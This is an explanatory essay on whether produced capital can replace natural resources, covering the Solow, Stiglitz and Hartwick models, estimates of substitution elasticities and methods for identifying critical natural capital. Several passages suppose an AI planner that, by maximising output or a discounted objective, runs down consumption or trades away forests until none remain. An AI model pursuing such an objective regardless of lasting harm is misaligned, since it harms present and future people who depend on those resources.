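Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.1. If the number of machines doubles, the economy can produce the same output with one-eighth of the resource. If the number of machines grows by the same amount every year, from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, the resource use needed to keep output constant falls to 1/8, 1/27 and 1/64 of the first year's level. The total over all time never exceeds 1.21 times the first year's use, so a finite stock can supply it. If α and β were equal, resource use would fall only to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of the first year's level. The total would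 eventually exceed any finite stock, so the resource would run out.

Technical progress can replace growth in the number of machines. In Stiglitz's model, where population grows at a rate n and technology improves output at a rate λ, consumption per head can stay constant if n is less than λ/β. With β at 0.1, technical progress of only 0.2 per cent a year is enough for a population growing at just under 2 per cent. A small β helps because a slight improvement in overall productivity then makes up for a large fall in the resource.

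Dasgupta and Heal instead had their planner maximise the sum of well-being over all generations, with later well-being discounted. In the Cobb-Douglas case without technical progress, the best plan eventually lets consumption fall towards zero, even when α is greater than β and constant consumption is possible. As the resource dwindles, the return on new machines falls, and once it is below the discount rate the planner prefers to consume earlier. Stiglitz found that with technical progress and discounting, consumption per head keeps growing only if λ/β exceeds the discount rate. In the example above, λ/β is 2 per cent, so a planner with a 3 per cent discount rate would choose eventual decline, and one with a 1 per cent rate would choose growth.

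An AI planner may therefore not sustain consumption even if the economy can. It could have a correct model in which people can live equally well forever, and still run the economy down because its objective discounts the future.

Baumgärtner and colleagues note that the constant level of consumption Solow's economy can maintain might be below subsistence, in which case few people would want to call it sustainable.

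Solow and Stiglitz supported their optimism with estimates by William Nordhaus and James Tobin that put the elasticity above 1. But Stiglitz conceded in 1979 that the elasticity might fall as resources become scarcer, and Couix observes that estimates from a period when resources were plentiful cannot rule this out. In *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?*, Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym (2018) judge that substitutability in production may be only low to moderate.

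### Investing the proceeds of depletion

Solow showed that constant consumption was possible, and Hartwick proposed a rule for how much a society must save to achieve it. The Hartwick rule, as it is now called, is to invest all resource rents, meaning the value of the extracted resource minus the cost of extracting it. In a model with machines, minerals and labour, Hartwick showed that the efficient path on which investment exactly equals these rents keeps consumption per head constant. A path is efficient if nobody could consume more at one time without somebody consuming less at another.

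In the Cobb-Douglas economy with α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, resource rents are 10 per cent of output. Suppose output is 100 a year, machines are worth 300, and people consume 90 and invest 10 each year. After 30 years the machines are worth 600, and the economy still produces 100 a year while using one-eighth as much of the resource annually as it did at the start. With use falling in this way, a stock equal to 15 years of use at the initial rate would last for ever.

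The result relies heavily on Hartwick's assumption that machines do not wear out. If 5 per cent of them wore out every year, then by the time they were worth 2,000, replacing the worn-out ones would take the economy's entire output. Without technical progress, consumption could not stay constant.

*Investing Returns from Depleting Renewable Resource Stocks and Intergenerational Equity* (Hartwick, 1978) extended the rule to renewable resources, assuming unchanging technology and population. Society has to invest the value of any net decline in the stock. If a fishery grows by 100 tonnes in a year and boats catch 130, the rule requires investing the value of 30 tonnes. If they catch 100 tonnes or less, it requires no investment.

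Following the rule does not make a resource replaceable. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, a society that follows the rule could keep consumption constant for a time, but the resource would still run out and production would stop.

### Why maximising output is not enough

A planner that maximises output has no reason to follow even this rule. Suppose a country has oil worth 90 and machines worth 200, which produce output worth 40 a year. It can pump at most 30 worth of oil a year. Pumping costs nothing, the oil price is constant, and the machines do not wear out. Each additional 10 worth of machines adds 2 to yearly output.

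| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption if people spend the oil money | 70 | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Total capital at the end of the year | 260 | 230 | 200 | 200 |
| Consumption if they invest the oil money | 40 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Total capital at the end of the year | 290 | 290 | 290 | 290 |

A planner told to maximise this year's output will pump 30 of oil, bringing output to 70. Output is 70 whether people spend the oil money or invest it, so the planner has no reason to prefer either. Investing the money keeps total capital at 290, but spending it reduces the total to 260, which breaks the weak rule.

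If the planner instead maximises total output over four years, it will invest the oil money, because output then adds up to 286, compared with 250 if people spend it. It may invest far too much, since cutting consumption to the bare minimum would raise output further. In the fourth year it again has no reason to invest, because new machines would pay off only after its horizon ends. The planner invests only to raise output within the four years, and its objective never requires total capital to stay intact.

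Designers could add that requirement by using adjusted net saving, a measure the World Bank publishes for most countries. It starts with national saving, adds spending on education as an investment in skills, and subtracts the wear on machines and buildings, the depletion of minerals, energy and forests, and the damage from some kinds of pollution. If a country saves 20 per cent of its income and spends 4 per cent on education, but loses 12 per cent to wear, 9 per cent to depletion and 5 per cent to pollution, its adjusted net saving is −2 per cent, and it is becoming poorer despite its high saving. In the oil example, adjusted net saving in the first year is −30 if people spend the oil money and zero if they invest it.

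Inclusive wealth, also called comprehensive wealth, measures stocks of capital such as machines, skills, forests and minerals. It multiplies the amount of each by its accounting price and adds up the results. Adjusted net saving approximates the yearly change in this total. Femia, Grammatikopoulou and colleagues write in *Issue paper on Natural capital* that the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies, treats past development as sustainable if comprehensive wealth has not declined in real terms. They identify this as a weak-sustainability argument.

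Inclusive wealth is a sum, but whether it treats one kind of capital as a perfect replacement for another depends on the prices. If accountants raise the price of forest steeply as forest becomes scarce, the sum can reflect an elasticity of 0.5 or less. If they hold the price constant, it behaves like the simple sum in the first row of the welfare table. Drupp and colleagues report that the World Bank held the real value of forest ecosystem services per hectare constant over time in its 2021 wealth accounts. A planner that maximised such an account would keep trading forest for factories at the same rate until no forest remained.

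### Whether production can escape physical limits

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who had taught Daly, rejected the production formulas behind these results. In his view, the economy has to obey thermodynamics, the physics of energy and its transformations, and no economic model should ignore this.

One of his arguments was that machines take resources to build, so building more of them would exhaust the resource faster. Couix replies that Solow's model already allows for this, since its machines are made from output that took resources to produce. The mathematics is consistent, and the dispute is over whether output per unit of resource can really rise without limit.

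Georgescu-Roegen also distinguished the materials that a process transforms from the workers and tools that transform them. A carpenter with a better saw wastes less wood, but the saw cannot become part of the table. By this argument, extra capital can only reduce waste. Couix considers this a real limit on how much material can be saved as long as the product stays the same. A new design might give people an equally good table with less wood, though Georgescu-Roegen believed that design improvements would also reach a limit.

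After Georgescu-Roegen's death, the journal *Ecological Economics* devoted a special issue to his work in 1997. Daly used his own contribution to renew the attack on Solow and Stiglitz. According to the editorial, *Answering Georgescu-Roegen* (1997), Daly's piece came so close to a direct challenge that the journal gave Solow and Stiglitz the chance to respond.

Daly compared the Cobb-Douglas function to a recipe in which a cook can make a cake a thousand times bigger by stirring faster and using larger bowls and ovens, with no extra ingredients. The function does allow this kind of substitution. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, a kitchen ten times as large could bake the same cake from a thousandth of the flour, sugar and eggs. A real cake cannot weigh more than its ingredients, because matter is conserved.

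An engine that draws heat from a source at 800 kelvin and releases it into surroundings at 300 kelvin can turn at most 62.5 per cent of that heat into work, however well engineers build it. Georgescu-Roegen extended this kind of limit to energy extraction and to technology in general. Couix objects that pumping oil is different, because the oil was already in the ground and is not made from the energy workers spend extracting it.

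Solow answered that the law of entropy, by which usable energy steadily becomes unusable, had no immediate practical importance for modelling "a brief instant of time in a small corner of the universe". Daly replied that nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice, which matters in practice to any economy that runs on coal. Daly's argument is stronger here, because the law limits what an engine can do today as well as describing the distant fate of the universe.

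Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, made a stronger defence. He measured output by the value of its services, not by its weight. Drinks cans used much less aluminium than they had a few years earlier, and a calculator weighing a few ounces had replaced pounds of machinery. More precise machines, made from abundant materials, could also reduce the waste of scarce materials.

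If output means value, the conservation of matter alone does not limit it. People can make a kilogram of metal into a more useful device and later recycle it into another. Robert Ayres, who also commented in the special issue, doubted that there is any finite limit to the services a given material can provide. But Stiglitz's examples show only that people can get more value from each kilogram, not that they can do so without end. A can that gets thinner every year will eventually be unable to hold a drink, and further progress would then require a different way to deliver the drink or a different source of pleasure.

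Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. Daly did not show how limits on mass and energy translate into limits on value, and Stiglitz's way of measuring output omits its physical side. Couix also finds that the formulas do not represent the changes Solow meant by "substitution", such as switching from oil to coal, buying less resource-intensive goods or adopting fuel-saving equipment. The model has only one resource, one product and one kind of capital, so it cannot show whether any of these changes is available.

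The formulas also concern oil and minerals, which people use up in production. Economists later extended the idea of substitution to all natural capital, including ecosystems and a stable climate, which the 1974 results did not cover.

Stiglitz also argued that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years. Economists wrote them as if they ran to infinity, but "no one takes these limits seriously". Daly and others objected that this horizon is too short for resource depletion or climate change. The choice of horizon matters a good deal in the Hartwick example, where output is 100 and people invest 10 a year. After 60 years, the economy uses one twenty-seventh of the resources it used at the start, which is ambitious but perhaps imaginable for some materials. After 1,000 years, it uses about one forty-thousandth. A human economist can stop trusting the formula somewhere between those dates.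 An AI planner using the same formula with an endless horizon would rely on both figures equally, unless its designers specified where the formula stops being credible.

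## Evidence on how far other capital replaces nature

A planner managing a real economy would need measured elasticities of substitution, usually more than one. Its production model has to reflect how far machines can replace fuel or farmland, and its objective has to reflect how far income makes up for a lost landscape. Economists have tried to measure both, but their methods and results differ widely.

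The word "substitutes" can be confusing because its definition varies. Economists who study production usually call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity between them is above zero, meaning that firms use at least slightly more of one when the other becomes expensive. Economists who study preferences usually reserve the word for elasticities above 1. Machines and oil with an elasticity of 0.4 are substitutes under the production definition, but in Solow's model an economy with that elasticity could not sustain any constant level of consumption forever.

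### Machines in place of energy

Most production studies have measured energy, because the 1973 oil crisis made it urgent to know whether industry could use less fuel and better machines. In the estimates Cohen and colleagues reviewed, the figures for capital and energy in manufacturing range from about −22 to almost 19. A negative number means that firms buy less machinery when energy becomes more expensive.

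Part of this disagreement arises because studies define elasticity differently. The early studies used the Allen elasticity, which measures how the quantity of one input responds to the price of another. It is very sensitive to energy's share of total costs, which is below 3 per cent in most industries. Many later studies use the Morishima elasticity, which tracks the ratio between two inputs, as in the butter and olive oil example. Morishima estimates for capital and energy range from −0.1 to 3.8, and many are below 1.

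Cohen and colleagues trust few of these numbers. Most of the studies use totals for a country or a whole industry. If energy becomes expensive and a country makes less steel and more clothing, its energy use per unit of output falls, even though no steelworks has replaced energy with machines. Large industries also influence energy prices through their own demand, so researchers cannot just treat price as the cause and demand as the effect. Many studies assume that technical progress saves every input equally, so an invention that mainly saves fuel will look like a response to fuel prices.

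Researchers can also mistake relocation for substitution. When a country tightens its environmental rules, firms may move polluting production abroad and ship the goods back. Data from that country alone would show less pollution per unit of income, even though the world had not replaced any nature with other capital.

Cohen and colleagues considered only two of the studies reasonably reliable. Dissou and Ghazal examined Canadian metal and cement producers from 1961 to 2003. Including margins of error, their estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and energy range from 0.13 to 0.69 for metals and from 0.16 to 0.53 for cement, too low for either industry to adapt easily to a large rise in energy prices. Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte found that clean and dirty energy replace each other fairly well in 26 countries. The finding is encouraging for the climate, but it concerns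 switching between energy sources rather than using less energy.

Because so few estimates remained, Cohen and colleagues turned to engineering studies of paper, steel and cement. American cement makers used 30 per cent less energy per tonne in 1997 than in 1970. In the US paper industry, a study of 45 available technologies found that the cost-effective ones would cut energy use by 16 per cent, and the best ones, regardless of cost, would cut it by 31 per cent. China, which started with less efficient plants, cut the energy needed for a tonne of steel by 31 per cent in eight years.

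In rich countries, these industries reduced their energy use per tonne by 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. Over 40 years, a rate of 1.25 per cent cuts the energy needed per tonne by about 40 per cent, but if production grows by two-thirds, total energy use does not fall. Industry's energy demand rose by 79 per cent between 1973 and 2014. Cohen and colleagues conclude that substitutability in these industries is low to moderate.

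An optimist could object that rising energy use shows only that demand grew faster than savings, and that many more savings may still be available at a higher energy price. The engineering studies also cover known equipment at individual plants, and leave out breakthroughs and changes in what people buy. Substitution is often easier for an industry than for a plant. For example, an electricity industry can close a coal power station and build solar farms, even though the station itself cannot run on sunlight.

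### Water and fertiliser in place of land

Farmers replace land by growing more on each hectare. Cereal production per hectare has more than doubled since 1960, thanks to fertiliser, irrigation, pesticides, machines and new crop varieties. Without these gains, farmers would have had to clear far more forest and grassland to grow the same amount of food.

Keeping up that pace will be harder. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2013 estimate by Ray and colleagues that yields would have to rise by 2.4 per cent a year to double crop production by 2050. Maize yields were rising by 1.6 per cent a year, soybean by 1.3, rice by 1.0 and wheat by 0.9. In many regions farmers already use so much fertiliser that adding more does little to raise yields, and crops take up only 30 to 50 per cent of the nitrogen applied.

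Sub-Saharan Africa has more room to raise yields, since many fields there lack nutrients and water that farmers elsewhere routinely supply. Balmford, Green and Scharlemann projected that developing countries would need 1 per cent more cropland to meet demand if yields grew quickly, and 53 per cent more if they grew slowly.

Much of what replaced land was other natural capital, including water. Irrigated land makes up 16 per cent of farmland and produces 40 per cent of the world's crops, but farmers in parts of India, China, Pakistan, the Middle East and the United States are pumping too much groundwater. Researchers who measured only land and harvests would count this as successful substitution until the groundwater ran out.

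### Estimates from 67 countries

Markandya and Galinato (2007), in *How substitutable is natural capital?*, reached a more optimistic result for land. They compared countries using a nested version of the constant-elasticity formula, which combines inputs in stages so that different inputs can have different elasticities. In the study's figures for 67 countries, as listed by Cohen and colleagues, the elasticity between land and a combination of machines and human skills was 1.14, and the corresponding figure for energy was 0.48.

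If a planner takes the land elasticity of 1.14 literally and gives land a weight of 0.1, the formula implies, strangely, that an economy with no land could still produce about 42 per cent of its present output. No country in the data was close to having no land, so the comparison is not evidence of what would happen there. With the same weight on energy and an elasticity of 0.48, the formula implies that no number of machines could maintain present output once energy fell below about 12 per cent of its current level.

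Trade may also explain part of the land result. A country can prosper with little farmland by importing food from countries with more, but the world as a whole cannot. Cohen and colleagues add that the study relies on national totals from a narrow period, and that countries differ in regulation and many other things that affect production.

### The Panama Canal and Europe's forests

An investment can make natural capital more useful instead of replacing it. The Panama Canal's locks lift ships with fresh water from the surrounding watershed. In *Complementarity (Not Substitution) between Natural and Produced Capital*, Rouhi Rad, Adamowicz and colleagues (2021) studied the canal's expansion and found that the produced and natural capital were complements.

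Rouhi Rad and colleagues distinguish stocks of capital from the services they provide. A reservoir and a forest that releases rainwater slowly can both supply water in the dry season, so one may replace the other. But larger canal locks can carry more trade, which may raise the value of everything that keeps them supplied with water, including the forest. The authors conclude that whether an investment replaces nature or makes it more valuable depends on the investment, and may be unclear beforehand. A planner that uses one fixed elasticity between "machines" and "nature" could not represent this.

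Investment in nature has limits as well. *Assessing ecological infrastructure investments* (Adamowicz, Calderon-Etter and colleagues, 2019) examined a scheme of voluntary contracts to change land use in the canal's watershed. The scheme's benefits were 4.9 times its costs, but it would convert only about 1,840 of the watershed's 279,000 hectares. Physical and social constraints prevented a much larger programme, so the high return on those hectares does not reliably indicate what the rest would yield.

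In *Ecosystem Services in a Simple Macroeconomic Framework*, a discussion paper from the European Commission's economics department, Döhring, Grammatikopoulou and colleagues (2025) added forest services to a production function for EU countries. They simulated forest degradation 25 and 60 years ahead and found that the economic loss could be sizeable, particularly if machines and workers cannot easily replace what forests do. The size of the loss depends on this elasticity of substitution, which they assumed instead of measuring, and they call their figures purely illustrative.

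### What people say they would pay

People rarely buy ecosystem services directly, so economists often use surveys to estimate how much people value them. Researchers typically ask people how much they would pay to protect a wetland or improve a city's air. They can then calculate the income elasticity of willingness to pay, which is the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when income rises by 1 per cent.

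In the constant-elasticity formula, the income elasticity of willingness to pay for nature equals 1 divided by the elasticity of substitution. If people's incomes double while nature stays the same, they will pay only a little more for nature when other goods replace it easily, because they can enjoy the extra income without more nature. They will pay a lot more if other goods replace it poorly, since extra income is then worth much less without more nature.

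Drupp and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 studies in 74 countries. After adjusting for differences such as survey method and type of service, they estimated an income elasticity of 0.59, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.72. People with twice the income would therefore be willing to pay about 1.5 times as much. The formula from the last section then gives an elasticity of substitution of 1.7, with an interval from 1.38 to 2.22.

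| Group of estimates | Income elasticity | Implied elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|
| All services | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Water purification and waste treatment | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Climate regulation | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| Biodiversity | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Spiritual and religious values | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| Quarter of estimates with the highest incomes | 1.91 | 0.5 |

The pattern across services is plausible, since a treatment plant can clean water but cannot replace a sacred grove. However, many surveys cover several services at once, and the estimates' margins of error overlap. The estimate for the highest incomes is especially uncertain. If it is right, richer people find nature harder to replace, and the elasticity of substitution should fall if a planner makes everyone rich.

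### Choosing between money and trees

Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off more directly in *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*. In early 2024, they ran an online experiment with more than 2,000 people in Germany, each of whom made 30 choices about how to divide a budget between income and planting forest trees. The researchers varied the price of trees relative to income from 0.3 to 3 by topping up the donations.

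A participant's response to these prices reveals the elasticity. If trees became three times as expensive relative to income, someone with an elasticity of 1.7 would reduce the ratio of trees to income by about 85 per cent, and someone with an elasticity of 0.4 by about 36 per cent.

Drupp and colleagues report an elasticity of complementarity, which is 1 divided by the elasticity of substitution. The median among the 1,428 people in their main analysis was 2.48, which implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.4. *Heterogeneous complementarity preferences and the value of nature* (Drupp, Meya and colleagues, 2026), the revised version from January 2026, again gives a median of around 2.5.

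For some participants the choices were hypothetical. For others, the researchers picked one choice at random and carried it out, paying the income and planting the trees. Some participants chose between trees and money for themselves, and others between trees and money for the German finance ministry. Neither difference changed the elasticities much, though participants gave more weight to income when it was their own.

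Participants' elasticities of substitution varied widely. The middle half were between about 0.08 and 0.84, and fewer than a quarter were above 1. A fifth of participants treated money and trees as almost perfect complements.

Using one average elasticity for everyone can understate how much people value nature. Suppose consumption is four times as abundant as nature, and two people give both equal weight. If their elasticities of complementarity are 0.5 and 2.5, they would give up 2 and 32 units of consumption for another unit of nature, or 17 on average. If both had the average elasticity of 1.5, each would give up only 8.

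How much differences between people raise average willingness to pay depends heavily on the most extreme participants. In a 2024 illustration, Drupp and colleagues capped the highest tenth of the elasticities of complementarity at about 65 and found that these differences raised average willingness to pay by a factor of 17.5. In their January 2026 slides, *Complementarity Preferences*, Drupp, Meya and colleagues left out elasticities above 50, and the factor was only 2.3.

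### Why the two methods disagree

A planner would make opposite decisions with these two results. The drastic plan in the last section multiplied consumption by ten and cut nature to a twentieth. From a starting welfare of 1, the plan raises welfare to about 8 if the elasticity is 1.7 and lowers it to about 0.23 if the elasticity is 0.4.

The gap may arise partly because Germans are unusual. Drupp and colleagues point out that Heckenhahn and Drupp's analysis of German surveys, which drew on only 36 studies, found an income elasticity of around 3. Both methods therefore suggest an elasticity of substitution well below 1 in Germany. Running the experiment in other countries would show how much of the gap comes from Germans being unusual.

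Errors in the data could also widen the gap between the survey and experimental results. Many surveys record income only in broad bands, and some do not specify whether it is before or after tax. Random errors in income usually make willingness to pay look less responsive to income than it is, which makes nature look easier to replace. In the experiment, people who chose less consistently tended to have lower elasticities of substitution, and Drupp and colleagues think noise in these people's choices is a plausible reason. They excluded 394 people whose choices were very inconsistent, but milder inconsistency could still have made nature look harder to replace.

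Another difference is that the meta-analysis compares people with different incomes, while the experiment compares one person's choices at different prices. Their results should match only if the constant-elasticity formula describes people's preferences correctly, and Drupp and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether it does.

The small amounts in the experiment raise a further doubt. A few more euros or trees barely change a participant's total income or Germany's total forest. Even someone with an elasticity of 0.4 between total income and all of nature should have treated the euros and trees in the game as almost interchangeable, and spent each budget on whichever was the better bargain. Most participants divided their budgets more evenly. They may have judged the amounts in the game in isolation from these totals, or enjoyed giving something each time. Economists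 originally used this kind of game to study fairness, and someone who always splits evenly out of fairness will look like someone for whom money cannot replace trees.

The surveys avoid this problem because they compare total incomes, but they depend on what people say and on the formula that converts their answers into an elasticity. Neither 1.7 nor 0.4 is reliable enough to copy into a planner's objective.

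### Losses outside the data

Even if the two methods agreed, their results would apply mainly to small changes. When a survey offered several levels of improvement, the meta-analysis used the one closest to present conditions. People may accept money for the loss of a small wood because there is another nearby, but feel differently about losing every wood in the country. Drupp and colleagues had to assume that preferences about small local projects also hold for the whole world.

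Production studies provide little evidence on natural services that have no price. Nobody charges a farmer for wild pollinators or a factory for a stable climate, so researchers cannot observe how they would respond if these services became expensive. Cohen and colleagues note that most studies therefore cover energy and materials, which firms buy. An elasticity of substitution between machines and energy does not show whether machines could replace a stable climate.

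Firms may also not know that an ecosystem is close to collapse, and so may keep using it heavily. A researcher who observed them would conclude that they could easily do without it. Cohen and colleagues point out that once a fish species is extinct, nobody can decide how much of it to replace with breadcrumbs in a fishcake.

These gaps matter more to a planner that controls investment across an economy than to an economist appraising one road or dam, because the planner can push land, water or wildlife to levels that no study has covered.

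### Whether technology widens substitution

Optimists can reply that past data also leave out future inventions. Dissou and Ghazal found that some elasticities in Canadian industry tripled between the 1960s and the early 2000s, and that elasticities in the metal industry jumped after the 1973 oil crisis. Scarcity gives firms a reason to look for replacements, so an elasticity measured while a resource is cheap may be too low. Substitution also gets easier over time because new technologies take time to spread.

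AI could strengthen this argument. Finding a replacement for a natural input is partly a research problem, so AI systems that speed up research could bring new materials, crops and industrial processes sooner. They could also help people run existing replacements better, for example by adjusting irrigation field by field. The production data that Cohen and colleagues reviewed end in 2009, so we cannot use them to tell whether AI is having this effect. We cannot use the forecasting model GATE either, because its production formula fixes the elasticity of substitution between machines and land at 1.

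An invention can reduce the need for nature without changing the elasticity of substitution. A more efficient furnace can halve the fuel needed for each tonne of steel, even if machines are no better at replacing the fuel that remains. Much of the optimists' evidence, including the growth in crop yields, may reflect this kind of saving. Such savings still help, but a planner that mistook them for a high elasticity would expect to be able to do without the natural input altogether.

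New technology can also create new dependencies on natural resources. Cohen and colleagues cite batteries, which need lithium, and solar cells and semiconductors, which need silicon. AI runs on semiconductors, so using it to help replace one natural input may increase demand for others. Better technology also does not by itself change what people want, so someone who values a forest for its own sake may not accept any replacement.

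### Engineered replacements in practice

Engineers have replaced several ecosystem services, at least in part. *Substitutability of natural and human capitals* (Rieb, Robinson and Bennett, 2023) gives the examples of filtration plants in place of forested watersheds, synthetic fertiliser in place of crop rotation, and seawalls in place of mangroves. Such replacements often work faster than natural capital, and people can control them more precisely and put them where they are needed.

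Most substitutes for nature replace one service, whereas an ecosystem usually provides several. A treatment plant can clean Kampala's wastewater, but it does not supply the papyrus, crops and fish that people got from the Nakivubo swamp. A seawall can hold back a storm surge but provides no habitat for young fish.

Fertiliser is probably the most successful replacement for nature, since it helped to double cereal yields, but it has also done damage. Cohen and colleagues cite a 1994 estimate that people had degraded 17 per cent of soils since 1945, usually through poor management of fertiliser and water, along with erosion and shortened fallow periods.

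Managed honeybees have a similarly mixed record. Rieb and colleagues cite a study by Cavigliasso and colleagues in which precision management of honeybees produced 70 per cent more pollinator visits and 13 per cent more fruit than conventional management. But in some landscapes honeybees interfere with wild bees. A farmer who brings in hives to make up for a shortage of wild bees may make the shortage worse and gain less pollination than expected.

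Rieb and colleagues built a simple simulation in which natural and human-made capital together produce an ecosystem service over 100 time steps. In some versions one kind of capital grows or declines, and in others one kind affects the other. They found that human-made capital can match what nature provides in the near term but still fail as a long-term replacement.

Suppose a swamp and a treatment plant each remove 100 tonnes of pollution in the first year. That year, they are perfect substitutes. If the swamp keeps removing 100 tonnes a year while the plant loses 3 per cent of its capacity every year, the swamp will remove 5,000 tonnes over 50 years and the plant about 2,600. Regular maintenance could keep the plant at 100 tonnes, but the city would have to pay for that maintenance as long as it needed clean water. The swamp could also lose capacity if the city drained part of it or sent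 it more sewage than it could absorb.

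## Critical natural capital and how it is identified

The estimates in the last section mostly describe small changes in goods that firms buy, so a planner could not use them to tell which natural stocks are essential to an economy. Ecological economists have tried to identify those stocks by asking what each one does and what would happen without it.

### From a stock to a standard

*A Framework for the Practical Application of the Concepts of Critical Natural Capital* (Ekins, Simon and colleagues, 2003) sets out a five-step method for identifying these critical stocks. The Nakivubo swamp can illustrate the steps.

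Researchers begin by describing the stock physically, listing its characteristics under air, water, land and habitats. For the swamp, these would include how fast water flows through it, what its soil is like and how much papyrus grows there.

Ekins and colleagues then work out which functions these characteristics make possible. Their four groups of functions are much the same as Dietz and Neumayer's, but they call the supply of raw materials a "source" function and the absorption of waste a "sink" function, and they widen amenity to include human health and other kinds of welfare. They also separate functions that serve people directly from the internal processes that keep an ecosystem going. People often don't notice those processes until something damages them, so surveys of what people would pay for nature may miss them.

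The third step is to judge how important each function is. Ekins and colleagues propose three tests: whether anything else could provide the same well-being, whether the loss would be irreversible, and whether it would risk "immoderate losses". The phrase comes from the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, who argued in 1952 that people should accept moderate losses, even likely ones, to avoid even a small chance of enormous losses.

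Ekins and colleagues do not specify whether a function has to pass all three tests or only one, and the choice greatly affects which functions count as essential. *Time for Science-Based National Targets for Environmental Sustainability* (Usubiaga-Liaño and Ekins, 2021) joins the tests with "or". On that reading, a function could count as essential just because its loss would be irreversible, even if people could easily do without it. If a function has to pass all three, the list is much shorter. The swamp's water cleaning would fail, since a treatment plant can do most of the same job, but a stable climate would pass.

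Next, researchers set a standard, the minimum condition for the stock to keep performing its function. Ekins and colleagues derive standards from seven principles. For example, people should harvest renewable resources no faster than they regrow and emit no more pollution than air, soil and water can absorb. A standard can describe the stock, such as a minimum number of fish, or the pressure on it, such as a maximum amount of sewage.

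The final step is to measure the gap between the standard and the present state. Suppose the bay beside Kampala can take 600 tonnes of nitrogen a year without harm, and the city sends it 900. If the cheapest way to remove a tonne costs 4 million shillings, closing the 300-tonne gap would cost 1.2 billion shillings a year. Analysts can add up the costs for different functions and compare the total with national output.

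This total includes only reversible gaps, because an irreversible gap has no cost of closing it. Once a species dies out, the cost of saving it drops out of the sum. A country could therefore look closer to sustainability in money terms after passing a point of no return, although the physical measure would still record the loss.

Ekins and colleagues also argue that researchers should start by assuming that nature is not replaceable. A researcher who assumes it is replaceable will convert everything to money and add it up. The total can show whether wealth has fallen, but not whether the conversion was justified. A researcher who keeps nature separate can examine each function and drop the assumption wherever a replacement works. This is a good reason to record natural stocks in physical units, but a weaker reason to protect all of them in the meantime, because protection has costs and studies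 like those in the last section can test replaceability directly.

Ekins and colleagues concede that ethics and attitudes to risk, as well as science, help to determine which losses count as unsustainable and which are worth accepting. Some functions, such as providing opportunities for outdoor recreation, may have no identifiable standard. For these, they suggest recording only whether conditions are getting better or worse.

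### Scores for whole countries

Usubiaga-Liaño and Ekins developed this method into the Environmental Sustainability Gap framework, which produces national scores. They distinguish between limits, standards and policy targets. If algae take over a lake once phosphorus passes 100 micrograms per litre, that concentration is the limit. Scientists might set the standard at 60 to leave a safety margin, and a government might adopt a policy target of 80 because reaching 60 would cost too much. An earlier attempt to measure the gap, by Ekins and Simon in 2001, relied mainly on policy targets, so it mainly measured the distance to government goals rather than to scientific standards.

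The framework's main index gives each indicator a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means the country meets the standard. It combines the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. Scores of 100, 100, 100 and 10 have an ordinary average of 78 but a geometric mean of 56, so high scores compensate less for a very low one.

In *The need for strong sustainability measures*, Ekins (2025) presented the framework to a South African seminar, where Usubiaga-Liaño reported the country's results. South Africa scored 57 for life support, 47 for source functions, 38 for sink functions and 31 for human health and welfare, for a combined score of 42.

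A second index compares each indicator's trend with the trend needed to meet the standard by 2030. For a river where pollution has to fall by 4 units a year, the score is 100 if pollution is falling that fast, 50 if it is not changing, and 0 if it is rising by 4 units a year. South Africa scored 23, and 12 of its 19 indicators were getting worse.

The main index still lets one function compensate for another. It is a geometric mean, which is a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, so its elasticity of substitution is 1. South Africa would keep its score of 42 if its result for health and welfare halved and its result for source functions doubled. Only a score of 100 guarantees that a country meets every standard, so a planner would have to meet each standard separately instead of maximising the index.

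Most official statistics could not support even this kind of score. Usubiaga-Liaño, Fairbrass and Ekins (2024), in *Strong sustainability and the environmental dimension of the Sustainable Development Goals*, examined four sets of indicators for the goals that UN members adopted in 2015. They selected the indicators that concern natural capital, excluding those that track things like environmental laws, and checked whether each had a numerical standard with a clear scientific rationale.

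| Indicator set | Indicators of natural capital | Those with a science-based standard |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 20 | 3 |
| OECD | 18 | 10 |
| Eurostat, the EU's statistical office | 20 | 0 |
| SDG Index, a ranking of countries | 20 | 13 |

Eurostat had numerical targets for three of its indicators, but all three targets were intermediate steps towards a sustainable level. Usubiaga-Liaño and colleagues also cite a 2019 UN report in which most of the improving environmental indicators measured policies, reporting or funding, while many of those that measured the environment itself were getting worse.

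The Global Biodiversity Framework, an international agreement to halt biodiversity loss, has the same weakness. *Mobilizing strong sustainability indicators to achieve global durability goals* (Calas, Usubiaga-Liaño and colleagues, 2026) points out that countries can report an index of threatened ecosystems under it without anyone having determined what value would be safe. The paper proposes adding standards to the UN's environmental accounts. *Strong sustainability in the SEEA and the wider indicator landscape* (Usubiaga-Liaño, Selomane and Comte, 2025) describes these accounts as neutral between weak and strong sustainability.

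Calas and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed list of critical natural capital exists, partly because what is critical can vary by place. They would set standards for as many stocks as possible and let experts and lawmakers choose the critical ones. Until that happens, official data would often show an AI planner that a stock was shrinking but not how much further it could safely shrink.

### How a threshold works

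In some ecosystems damage grows gradually with pressure, while in others it stays small until the pressure or the loss passes a threshold, and then becomes severe. A simple model of a fishery shows how this can happen.

Suppose a bay can hold at most 1,000 tonnes of fish. A stock of N tonnes grows each year by

0.4 × N × (1 − N/1,000)

The fish stock grows fastest, by 100 tonnes a year, when it totals 500 tonnes. A smaller stock has fewer fish to breed, and a larger one runs short of food.

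Boats catch 84 tonnes of fish every year. Growth exactly replaces this catch when the stock is either 300 or 700 tonnes. From any level above 300, the stock moves towards 700 and stays there. Below 300, the fish grow by less than the boats take, so the stock shrinks. Its growth then slows further, and the decline continues until no fish are left.

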